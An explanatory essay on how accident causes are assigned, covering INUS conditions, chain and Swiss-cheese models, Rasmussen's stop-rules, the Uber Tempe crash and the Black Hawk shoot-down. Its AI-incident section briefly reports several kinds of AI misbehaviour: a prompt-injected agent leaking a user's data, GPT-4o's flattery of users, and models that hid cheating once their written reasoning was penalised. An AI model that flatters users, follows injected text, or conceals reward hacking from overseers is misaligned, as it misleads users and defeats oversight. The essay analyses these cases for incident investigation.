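# Causality in complex sociotechnical systems with learning AI components

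## What does it mean to say that something caused an accident?

Accident causation is the branch of safety science that studies why harmful events happen and how to tell. Engineers look for causes to decide what to redesign, and courts look for them to decide who pays. Both tend to picture an accident as the last event in a sequence, which the investigator traces back towards its beginning. Since the 1980s, many safety researchers and philosophers have argued that this picture fails for the systems in which serious accidents now happen.

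A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. At a railway level crossing, for example, whether a train hits a car depends on the barrier, the signaller, the timetable and the local driver who knows that the barrier usually comes down two minutes early. Some of these systems now contain a learning component, a part whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data and which can change with retraining or use. An email spam filter is a familiar example, since nobody writes a specification of which messages it should block. Safety is often described as an emergent property of such systems, meaning that it arises from interactions among the parts and nobody can determine it by examining one part alone. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense because it can form even when every car in it works properly. In a feedback loop, an effect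 acts back on its own cause, as when a heater warms a room until the thermostat switches the heater off.

### Causes and conditions

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, but people who ask for "the cause" of a fire want to hear about the ignition. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that this habit has no scientific basis, and that the real cause is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". His example is a man who eats a certain dish and dies. He would have lived had he not eaten it, so the dish meets what lawyers call the but-for test. People call the dish the cause, although it killed him only in combination with his constitution, his state of health and perhaps even the weather. Mill thought that people single out the meal because it was an event, whereas the other conditions were states that already existed.

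People also do not consistently name the latest event as the cause. Mill called the selection "capricious". In one of his examples, people say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post. The sentinel would have prevented the surprise, but his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. People call his absence the cause because they want to insist on his duty.

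According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the line the law draws is often a matter of fact, because it rests on the ordinary difference between causes and "mere conditions". Roughly, they looked for a voluntary human act or something abnormal. A burning match under the curtains would count as the cause of a house fire because it is abnormal there, while the oxygen in the house is a mere condition. This test makes the choice of cause less capricious, but what counts as normal depends on the setting. In a factory process that has to run without oxygen, an oxygen leak is abnormal.

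Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, kept Mill's sets of conditions but explained how one member of a set can still deserve the name of cause. Experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. They also know that it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby or with a sprinkler in the right spot. What they mean is that the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y,

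P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

where neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. Here A is the short-circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y stands for all the other sets that could have started a fire. Mill had already treated the idea that each effect has only one possible cause as a simplification, and Y is where that point enters the formula. As Strevens (2007) notes, Mackie's 1974 version replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant", because some other factor might have filled A's place in the set.

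On this account, someone who says that A caused P on a particular occasion is usually claiming that A is at least an INUS condition of P, that A was present, that the rest of its set (X) was present, and that none of the rival sets (Y) was present. Fire investigators check these points when they trace the course of the flames and rule out the stove, and they can do so even if they cannot list everything in X and Y. Mackie considered this a merit of the account and compared it to knowing that somebody is at the door without knowing who.

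The inflammable material satisfies the definition as well as the short-circuit does, so the definition does not pick out a single cause. Mackie's answer was that a causal question always presupposes a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because everyone in that field had it. The two questions therefore have different correct answers.

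The discussion so far concerns claims about a single event, which should be distinguished from general claims such as "Eating sweets causes tooth decay." Mackie took that example to mean that eating sweets is an INUS condition of decay among people who have teeth, which allows for people who eat sweets without getting decay and for decay in people who don't eat sweets. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, made a similar general claim when it told the Senate that it could link most of the 36,560 American road deaths of 2018 directly to human error. Such a figure may be a good guide to policy, but it does not establish the actual cause of any one of those deaths, which depends on the conditions present that day.

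### Chains, dominoes and cheese

Most accident investigations also put these sets of conditions in time order. In the chain-of-events model, each event causes the next, ending in the loss, and removing any one event would have prevented the loss. The "root cause" is the event where the investigator stops tracing the chain backwards, following a stop-rule that is usually unstated.

Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, gave the model its best-known image in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He compared the sequence ending in an injury to a row of five dominoes, each knocking over the next: a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Heinrich advised removing the middle domino, because a manager can do something about an unsafe act or an unguarded machine but very little about a worker's ancestry.

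James Reason, a British psychologist, shifted attention from front-line workers towards designers and managers. In the Swiss cheese model, which grew out of his *Human Error* (1990), the slices are an organisation's layers of defence and the holes are their weaknesses. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the work. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up and a hazard passes through them.

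Safety researchers disagree about whether Reason's Swiss cheese model describes a chain of events. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, groups it with Heinrich's dominoes. Erik Hollnagel put it in a separate class of "epidemiological" models, because latent conditions resemble a weakened immune system more than a preceding event. Part of the dispute is about the word "chain". The slices are not a chain in Heinrich's sense, since they are all present at once and one does not topple the next. But linear causality, in which A causes B, B causes C and nothing acts back on A, allows branches. The cheese is a logical AND, because the hazard must find a hole in every slice to get through. Mackie's formula is an OR between several ANDs, and engineers draw the same structure as a fault tree. Influence runs one way through such a tree, however many branches it has. Reason described the holes as constantly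 opening, closing and shifting, but the drawing of the cheese does not show an accident, or a long run without one, acting back on them. The drawing is therefore linear in this sense, even if Reason's own account of organisations was richer.

"Linear" also has a mathematical sense, which writers on accidents often confuse with the causal one. A mathematically linear response is proportional, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the effects of separate inputs add up. Mill described the additive case in his chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, where a body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Neither sense of "linear" implies the other. When a driver brakes, influence runs one way, from pedal to friction to a stationary car, but doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so the process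 is causally linear and mathematically non-linear. If a heater's output is strictly proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and the one its owner wants, every equation is linear, but the heater and the room act on each other, so the causation runs in a loop. The fact that a small slip led to an enormous loss is therefore not evidence that the causes formed a loop.

### The Tempe crash

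At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and one employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the events before the impact to a fraction of a second. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

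| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
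| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The wrong labels contributed to the accident because the software was designed to drop an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. It then treated the object as new, so its calculations repeatedly lost the woman's steady movement across the road. When a label did persist, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. It had no built-in expectation that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and could project such a crossing only from the observed movement of an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not identify which parts of the software were learned. A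 trained classifier can produce unstable labels like these, but the rule about tracking history was an ordinary engineering decision.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a second design decision took effect. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently and unnecessarily, so they had programmed a one-second "action suppression" whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, though the operator received no alert that the second had begun. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the system would brake up to its limit. If not, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less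 severe. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before the vehicle hit her, at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation may overstate the system's performance, because it assumed ideal sensors and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, almost exactly the SUV's speed at that point. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, however, a standard XC90 also either missed the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting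 it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Inward-facing video shows her looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. She told investigators that she had been attending to the vehicle's tablet, but the tablet's data do not support this. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the decline in attention among people who monitor a machine that rarely fails.

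The operator worked for Uber, which had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more vehicles. Supervisors rarely looked at the inward-facing video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. Uber knew about the risk. In the eleven months to February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it trained operators to expect pedestrians to cross mid-block, which its software did not anticipate.

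Under the Arizona governor's executive orders, a company running such tests with a person in the vehicle had to follow ordinary traffic laws but did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. Federal guidance was voluntary. The woman was crossing where signs prohibited it, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The median she had come from had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

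### One link ahead of the rest

The NTSB sorted the factors behind the crash into three tiers. The "probable cause" was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as "contributing", "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as "further factors". In a concurring statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described the causes as a chain, calling darkness and the pedestrian "a few more links in the crash sequence".

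Mackie's definition does not distinguish the first tier of causes from the others. The operator's inattention was not sufficient for the crash, because on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road and nothing happened. Since she was inattentive on both laps, her inattention cannot explain why only the second was fatal. The difference was the woman in the road. Inattention does make the difference if the crash is compared with what would have happened under an attentive operator, and the Board's ranking fits this comparison. If the crash is instead compared with what would have happened in an ordinary XC90 whose driver was looking at a phone, the disabled braking probably makes the difference. The Board's statement of cause does not name the disabled braking, which is covered only implicitly, under "risk assessment".

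The ranking can be defended, because the operator was the safeguard on which Uber's whole design relied, she broke a rule she knew, and her act was voluntary and abnormal in Hart and Honoré's sense. But she also resembles Mill's sentinel, since her inattention created neither the pedestrian nor the speeding car. The NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation further weakens the ranking, because it makes her lapse partly a product of the job Uber gave her. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, but the order of its sentences partly does so anyway, especially in its short public summary, which replaces 19 findings with the one paragraph on probable cause.

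The Board's six recommendations follow a different order. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, which the statement of cause does not mention. Two went to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They treated the operator's conduct only as something for companies and regulators to manage, so the Board evidently thought that the factors useful to act on were among those it had ranked lower or left out.

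## Why do investigators of the same accident name different causes?

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but addressed four of its six recommendations to federal and state authorities. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent years studying nuclear plant control rooms, offered an explanation for this kind of mismatch in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). He argued that investigators make several choices before they name a cause, and that the facts of the accident only partly determine each choice.

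### From a flow of behaviour to a cause

Behaviour is continuous, but a causal explanation needs separate events, so an investigator must first divide it into events. The sentence "The operator failed to monitor the road" treats minutes of driving as one event, while the NTSB's timeline of the software divides the last 5.6 seconds into nine. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes a long series of glances look like a single act, and the second makes most of the events look like they happened inside the computer.

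People can find different causes even in the same sentence of a finished report. For *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson separately sorted the causes listed in NTSB reports and compared their results. In one report, the NTSB attributed a crash to a truck driver's inability to stop because the brakes were "poorly maintained and inadequately inspected". One analyst counted three causes, including an error by the driver. The other counted two and did not think the sentence blamed the driver. They also disagreed about whether the company or the regulator was responsible for the poor inspection.

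The investigator then has to recognise each piece as an event of some kind. Rasmussen drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who had found that people sort things by their resemblance to typical examples and seldom by a list of defining attributes. Everybody recognises a driver distracted by a phone as a typical event, but tracking software that discards an object's history needs a paragraph of explanation. How far an investigator must break an event down therefore depends on the audience. Most people will accept that a short-circuit caused a house fire, but an electrician may ask why the fuse did not blow. The investigator then has to split the short-circuit into smaller events until the electrician recognises each one.

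An investigator traces events backwards from the accident and has to stop somewhere. The search may end when the information runs out, when it reaches something abnormal but familiar that makes the accident understandable, or when it finds something with a known remedy. All three tend to stop the search at a person, because people's reasons leave few traces, everyone knows that people make mistakes, and retraining or a new rule is nearly always available as a remedy. Records can also wrongly point to the operator. According to *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how design induces error, if a device mishandles a user's attempt to correct an error, its log shows the result as though the user had asked for it.

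*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes a case from the Second World War in which an investigator kept looking after finding pilot error. Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, investigated why B-17 bombers so often crashed on landing. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, which could be called pilot error. Chapanis noticed that the two controls had identical switches next to each other, and that pilots used them one after the other during the busiest part of the flight. He attached a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge shape to the other, and these errors almost disappeared. The pilots' mistakes and the identical switches both caused the crashes, but Chapanis found a fix that worked only by examining the switches.

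### Explaining, blaming and improving

Rasmussen thought that where an investigator stops tracing causes depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who only wants to understand an accident stops at a familiar abnormality. If a valve failed, and valves of that type sometimes fail, they accept the valve failure as the cause. But if the consequences were so grave that the designer should have chosen a better valve, they go on to examine the designer's role, and if an alert operator could have caught the problem in time, they examine the operator's.

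Someone allocating blame looks for a person who erred while having "power of control" over the act. The law has traditionally held that people lack this control when they act under physical force or during an epileptic seizure. Rasmussen asked whether the law should also consider psychological conditions, because ordinary work trains operators into habits that fail them in unfamiliar situations. His question applies to the Tempe crash, where the operator had supervised the vehicle on the same route many times. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

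An investigator who wants to prevent accidents can stop tracing causes at a normal condition if changing it would help. By the time of the crash, Uber normally put one operator in each vehicle, but a second might well have seen the woman in time. The choice of stop-rule therefore has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones, as Rasmussen (1991) noted in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*.

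A cause identified for one purpose creates confusion when people use it for another. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration assigned 94 percent of road crashes to the driver. Read and colleagues note that others have repeated this figure as "94% of serious accidents are caused by human error". The agency's survey had an unusually explicit stop-rule. For each crash, the agency recorded a "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash, and warned readers not to treat it as the cause. People then used the figure to argue for replacing drivers with automation, but that argument depends on what would happen without the driver, which the survey did not measure.

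### Tokens, types and thermostats

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the word "the", from its tokens, the separate occurrences of that word on a page. An accident investigation records tokens, such as a particular driver, road and evening. Rasmussen objected that removing one link from the recorded chain of events would only prevent the same combination from recurring, which it probably never would have done anyway.

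To prevent future accidents, an investigator has to address a type of accident. Tempe addressed one crossing place when it replaced the decorative bricks on the median with rocks, while Uber addressed every pedestrian and cyclist its software might mislabel when it changed the software so that a reclassified object kept its tracking history. But the accident itself doesn't determine which type it belongs to. A report on aircraft certification from the US National Academies describes a hypothetical plane that, after several small abnormalities, takes longer than expected to slow down on landing. This could be a catastrophe on a short runway with water at the end, but might be a minor incident on a long one. Investigators who define the type by its outcome would leave out the minor incident, although nearly everything that went wrong was the same.

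Rasmussen's second argument would hold even if investigators agreed on all of this. Investigators who derive a remedy from a causal chain assume that the rest of the system will stay the same, but people and organisations adapt to the remedy. He compared this to opening a window to cool a room whose heating is controlled by a thermostat. The heater works harder until the room is back at the set temperature, so anyone who wants a cooler room has to change the setting. In a factory, the setting might be the output that managers expect from each shift. If they add a ten-minute safety check and expect the same output, the staff will try to save ten minutes elsewhere. Rasmussen's later model of drift, from 1997, describes how such adjustments can move an organisation towards an accident.

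The comparison is good, but it can overstate how fully people compensate for safety measures. A heater has a maximum output, so with enough windows open the room does get colder. Chapanis's rubber wheel also didn't change the pilots' goals, yet they did not return to their old rate of mistakes, presumably because they gained nothing by confusing flaps with landing gear. A driver with better brakes, on the other hand, can use them to arrive sooner. Compensation seems most likely where a safety measure obstructs something people want or lets them get more of it. How much of the safety benefit is lost to compensation has to be measured case by case.

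### Do investigators really stop at the operator?

Richard Holden, a human factors researcher, examined the causes that the NTSB gave for US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006. In *People or Systems?* (2009), he reported that investigators implicated the flight crew in 96 percent of the accidents and named no cause other than the crew's actions in 81 percent.

Holloway and Johnson came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same agency. They analysed 114 major reports from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, rail, road, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. Organisations accounted for about half of all the causes cited and individuals for about a third. Only 15 or 16 of the reports, depending on the analyst, cited individuals but no organisations, while 33 or 40 cited organisations but no individuals. The two analysts also counted maintenance failures as individual ones and assigned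 doubtful cases to human error, choices that worked against their own conclusion. Aviation fitted the critics' view better than the other modes did, but only 9 of 30 aviation reports cited individuals alone, far below 81 percent.

The periods overlap, so much of the gap probably comes from which reports each study used and how it classified the causes. Holloway and Johnson left out the short "accident briefs" that the NTSB uses to close most of its cases. Investigations that end in a brief have less time and fewer people, and they run out of information sooner. Holloway and Johnson's result is good evidence that a well-resourced investigation can find causes beyond the operator, but they made no claim about the briefs.

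Their figures for the 21 highway reports show a pattern that closely fits Tempe. Human error made up 43 to 45 percent of the probable causes but only 17 to 22 percent of the contributing factors. Design made up 2 to 8 percent of the probable causes and around 30 percent of the contributing factors. Every report that cited an individual also cited an organisation. The investigators looked well beyond the driver, but they were more likely to name the driver in the first sentence.

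Neither count can show how much danger flight crews add, because crews also correct faults before they matter, and those flights produce no accident reports. The NASA paper *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* makes this criticism of safety data in general, arguing that the industry collects a great deal of data about failures and very little about what people do to keep flights safe, so it bases decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample.

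Investigators' findings also depend on what their instructions tell them to look for. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). They classed the models in all eight as "complex linear", Hollnagel's term for the class that includes the Swiss cheese model. The manuals covered people, technology, organisation and information. An investigator who followed one would therefore look for organisational causes, much as the NTSB's major investigations did, but would have nowhere obvious to record a feedback loop. The study did not give the same accident to teams with different manuals, so it is better evidence of what the manuals ask for than of what investigators do with them. Investigators may find the influence hard to notice because, as an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) points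 out, the models behind their methods are rarely visible or explicitly recognised.

In the manuals, the causes typically became the list of things to fix, a principle the study calls "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". In practice, other considerations also help determine which remedies investigators recommend, as Lundberg and colleagues (2010) found in *What you find is not always what you fix*. Recommendations are therefore an imperfect guide to what investigators thought had caused the accident.

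### Where AI incident reports stop

People are still writing the stop-rules for AI incidents. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis". But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observed that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

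Little information is available about most AI incidents. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers help to maintain, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents. Most entries contain only core details, such as a title and the system involved, and contributors rarely use the fields for classifying causes, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Incident archives rely largely on public material, which seldom includes a user's prompts, an agent's browser history or the reasoning it wrote before acting. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these records and give investigators access to them.

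Classification schemes also limit how far investigators trace causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository as perhaps the most prominent causal one. It classifies a harm by which entity caused it, whether the entity intended it, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its designers made it for risks in general, and MIT's incident tracker now applies it to particular incidents. Under such a scheme, somebody classifying the Tempe crash has to choose a human or an AI as the entity. The "human" category does not distinguish the operator from the managers who removed her colleague, and choosing "AI" leaves out the engineers who wrote the one-second delay.

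Ezell and colleagues trace causes further back. Their framework, for AI agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, starts from a "cognitive error", a flaw in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Contextual factors, such as a misleading web page, can contribute to this error, as can system factors, such as training data, training methods and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Suppose malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could filter the agent's inputs better, or somebody could block the website. When a factor could belong to either group, as a badly specified reward could, they advise analysts to choose the group that best helps them find a remedy, deliberately adopting Rasmussen's third stopping condition.

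None of the three groups of factors in Ezell and colleagues' framework covers the organisation. The aviation scheme they cite as a precedent has "organizational influences" as one of its four levels. Their framework includes the developer's training and design choices, but has no separate category for the reasons behind them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Under the framework, this comes under system factors, and OpenAI suggested that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. OpenAI's later account also said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that the company released it anyway because trial users liked it. An engineer can stop at the training changes, but a regulator would have good reason to examine the release decision as well.

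The distinction between types and tokens also applies to software, as two failures of xAI's chatbot Grok show. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI traced to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. In July it produced antisemitic posts, and xAI named as the "root cause" an update to other code that ran before the model. These are two incidents if classified by mechanism, but one type of incident happening twice if classified as changes to Grok's inputs that reached the public without adequate checks. Fixing only the wording of the May instructions would not have prevented the July failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists whether a repeated failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question. Rasmussen's point about tokens is also weaker here than in a factory, because one faulty instruction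 can produce the same failure for thousands of users on the same day, so removing it prevents many failures that would otherwise have happened.

His point about adaptation applies more directly. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which researchers penalised models for writing out reasoning about how to cheat on their tasks. Strong penalties could lead the models to hide the misbehaviour, so the remedy could damage the record that the next investigator would need.

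Researchers can avoid this dispute by classifying how people responded to an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) does this using 9,705 entries from three public collections. Responses are easier to observe than causes, but they reflect the responder's interests. A company that mainly fears bad publicity may respond with a press statement, which reveals little about why its system failed.

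### What an investigator's purpose does not change

A prosecutor and a brake engineer can agree on everything that happened in Tempe, including that the woman would probably have lived if the operator had been watching or if the Volvo's own braking had been on. They name different causes because they have different jobs. Rasmussen's argument about stop-rules does not show that causes exist only in the investigator's mind. Whether the Volvo's braking would have slowed the car does not depend on who is asking, and Volvo's simulations are evidence about it, although their assumptions were generous. Investigators also disagree about some facts, such as whether the operator had been looking at the vehicle's tablet or at her phone.

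Dividing behaviour into events is harder to dismiss, because investigators do it before they choose any cause. A timeline of the last six seconds omits the disabled braking, because the braking was already off and stayed off. An investigator who works only from that timeline may never ask about the braking, and if nobody asks, nobody will test or repair it. This is a serious practical problem, but the disabled braking was still a cause even though the timeline omitted it.

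Even Rasmussen's thermostat example depends on causal relations that hold regardless of what anyone wants. It works because the thermostat setting controls the room's temperature, while an open window does not, as long as the heater can make up for the lost heat. Opening the window makes the heater run harder whether the person wants to cool the room or let out smoke.

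## Do accidents in complex systems have causes that can be found?

Rasmussen questioned how investigators choose among causes, but he did not doubt that causes existed. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, the philosopher Paul Cilliers and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr were more radical. In *The complexity of failure* (2011), they wrote that investigations that take complexity seriously "might stop looking for the 'causes' of failure or success".

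Some researchers distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated because it has a huge number of parts, but people can take it apart, put it back together and, in principle, describe it completely. It becomes part of a complex system when airlines fly it with tired crews who speak different languages and whose habits have drifted from the written procedures. Each part of a complex system responds to local information, and no part contains a full description of the system. The system's behaviour comes from the relationships among its parts.

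### Five Newtonian assumptions

Dekker and colleagues think that accident investigators have inherited five assumptions from Newton's physics, and that all five fail in complex systems.

Decomposition is the assumption that a system fails because one of its parts has failed. After a Boeing 747 exploded off New York in 1996, investigators talked about finding the "eureka part", the broken component that would explain the loss of the aircraft. Dekker and colleagues object that accidents can come from the relationships between parts, even when every part works. Extra barriers and backups can even increase the risk, because each one adds new relationships.

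Cause-effect symmetry is the assumption that every effect has a definite cause, and that a large effect has a large one. Their counterexample is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged it. NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue rather than a flight risk, which let it prepare shuttles for launch faster. At the time, this looked like tens of thousands of other decisions. They conclude that the size of a disaster does not show how bad the decisions before it were.

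Under the assumption of foreseeability, anyone who knew the state of a system and the laws governing it could predict the harm, so people who failed to predict it must have been ignorant or careless. Dekker and colleagues reply that nobody can know this much about a complex system. People can estimate probabilities, and the outcome looks inevitable only afterwards.

Time-reversibility is the idea that investigators can work back from the wreckage to what happened. But the system keeps changing, partly because of the accident, so they examine a different system from the one that produced the accident. Unwritten routines and spoken hints may leave no trace. Investigators also have to choose what counts as an event, and Dekker and colleagues think that in doing so they create a story while believing they are uncovering one.

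The last assumption, complete knowledge, is that more facts bring an investigator closer to one true story. The objection is that every description leaves something out. Cilliers, quoted in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* (Dekker, 2011), adds that whatever a model omits still interacts with everything else, so nobody can tell how much the omission matters.

Dekker and colleagues want investigators to collect several accounts from people in different positions, even if these partly contradict each other, and to keep every conclusion open to revision. They say that when people disagree about what happened, no one should treat one person as right and the other as wrong. They deny that this makes every account equally good, but say there is no procedure for deciding which one is correct.

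"Newtonian" is a poor name for some of these assumptions. Newton's laws do not make effects proportional to their causes. Doubling a car's speed, for example, roughly quadruples its braking distance. Around 1890, the mathematician Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies move under these laws, a tiny difference in their starting positions can grow enormous. A world could follow Newton's laws exactly and still be impossible to predict, so some of the five assumptions can be true while others are false.

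### The Black Hawk shoot-down

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, were responsible for both flights.

Scott Snook, an army officer, studied the shoot-down for his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He began reading the records puzzled by the pilots' mistake, angry at the controllers and disappointed in the task force, but each time he finished "sympathetic and unnerved". He asked what was left if nobody had done anything wrong and nothing was abnormal. Dekker and colleagues took his study to show that "bad effects can happen with no causes".

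Snook went on to propose that practice had slowly drifted away from written procedure. His publisher, Princeton University Press, describes the book as accounting for "critical links in the causal chain of events".

Nancy Leveson and two colleagues analysed the same accident. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, all the physical equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. The official investigations named no single cause, and an official familiar with them counted more than 130 mistakes. So there was probably no "eureka part", but Leveson and colleagues had no trouble finding causes:

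- The helicopter pilots were using the identification code for flights outside the zone, because they did not know that there was a separate code for flights inside it.
- The F-15s had newer anti-jamming radios. Even on the same frequency, the helicopters could have talked to them only if the fighter pilots had switched the anti-jamming mode off, and their instructions did not tell them to do this for Black Hawks.
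- The fighter pilots had trained with photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground. None showed the extra fuel tanks that made these helicopters resemble the Russian ones that Iraq flew.
- The helicopters' flight plans went to F-16 pilots but not to F-15 pilots. The commander, who flew with the F-16s, assumed that everybody received them.

We can apply the but-for test to each of these. For example, if the F-15 pilots had known that friendly helicopters were in the area, they would probably not have fired.

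The claim that nobody did anything wrong is also doubtful. The rules required the lead pilot to get approval from an officer on the AWACS before attacking, but he did not wait for it. His wingman never positively identified the helicopters. Two experienced controllers were on board to guide the new AWACS crew, but one was taking a break and the other was asleep. This conduct may have been normal in that organisation, as Snook could answer, but normal conduct can still cause an accident, because Mill's conditions contribute to an effect whether or not they are unusual. Hart and Honoré observed that people look for something abnormal when they look for a cause, which may be why an accident without anything abnormal seems to have no cause.

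### The causality credo

Erik Hollnagel makes a different argument against the search for causes. He contrasts "Safety-I", which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with "Safety-II", which aims for as many as possible to go right. In his 2013 editorial *Is justice really important for safety?*, he says that Safety-I depends on a "causality credo" of three assumptions: accidents happen because something goes wrong, investigators can find and treat the causes, and all accidents can therefore be prevented. In *Safety-II in Practice* (2017), he calls this a belief "or even a faith" in the law of causality.

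The conclusion about preventing all accidents does not follow from the other two assumptions unless "treat" means "remove". Someone may know exactly why an accident happened but be unable to remove the cause, or unable to afford to. If a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a wall, the cause is clear even though nobody could have prevented it. So rejecting the conclusion is no reason to doubt that accidents have causes.

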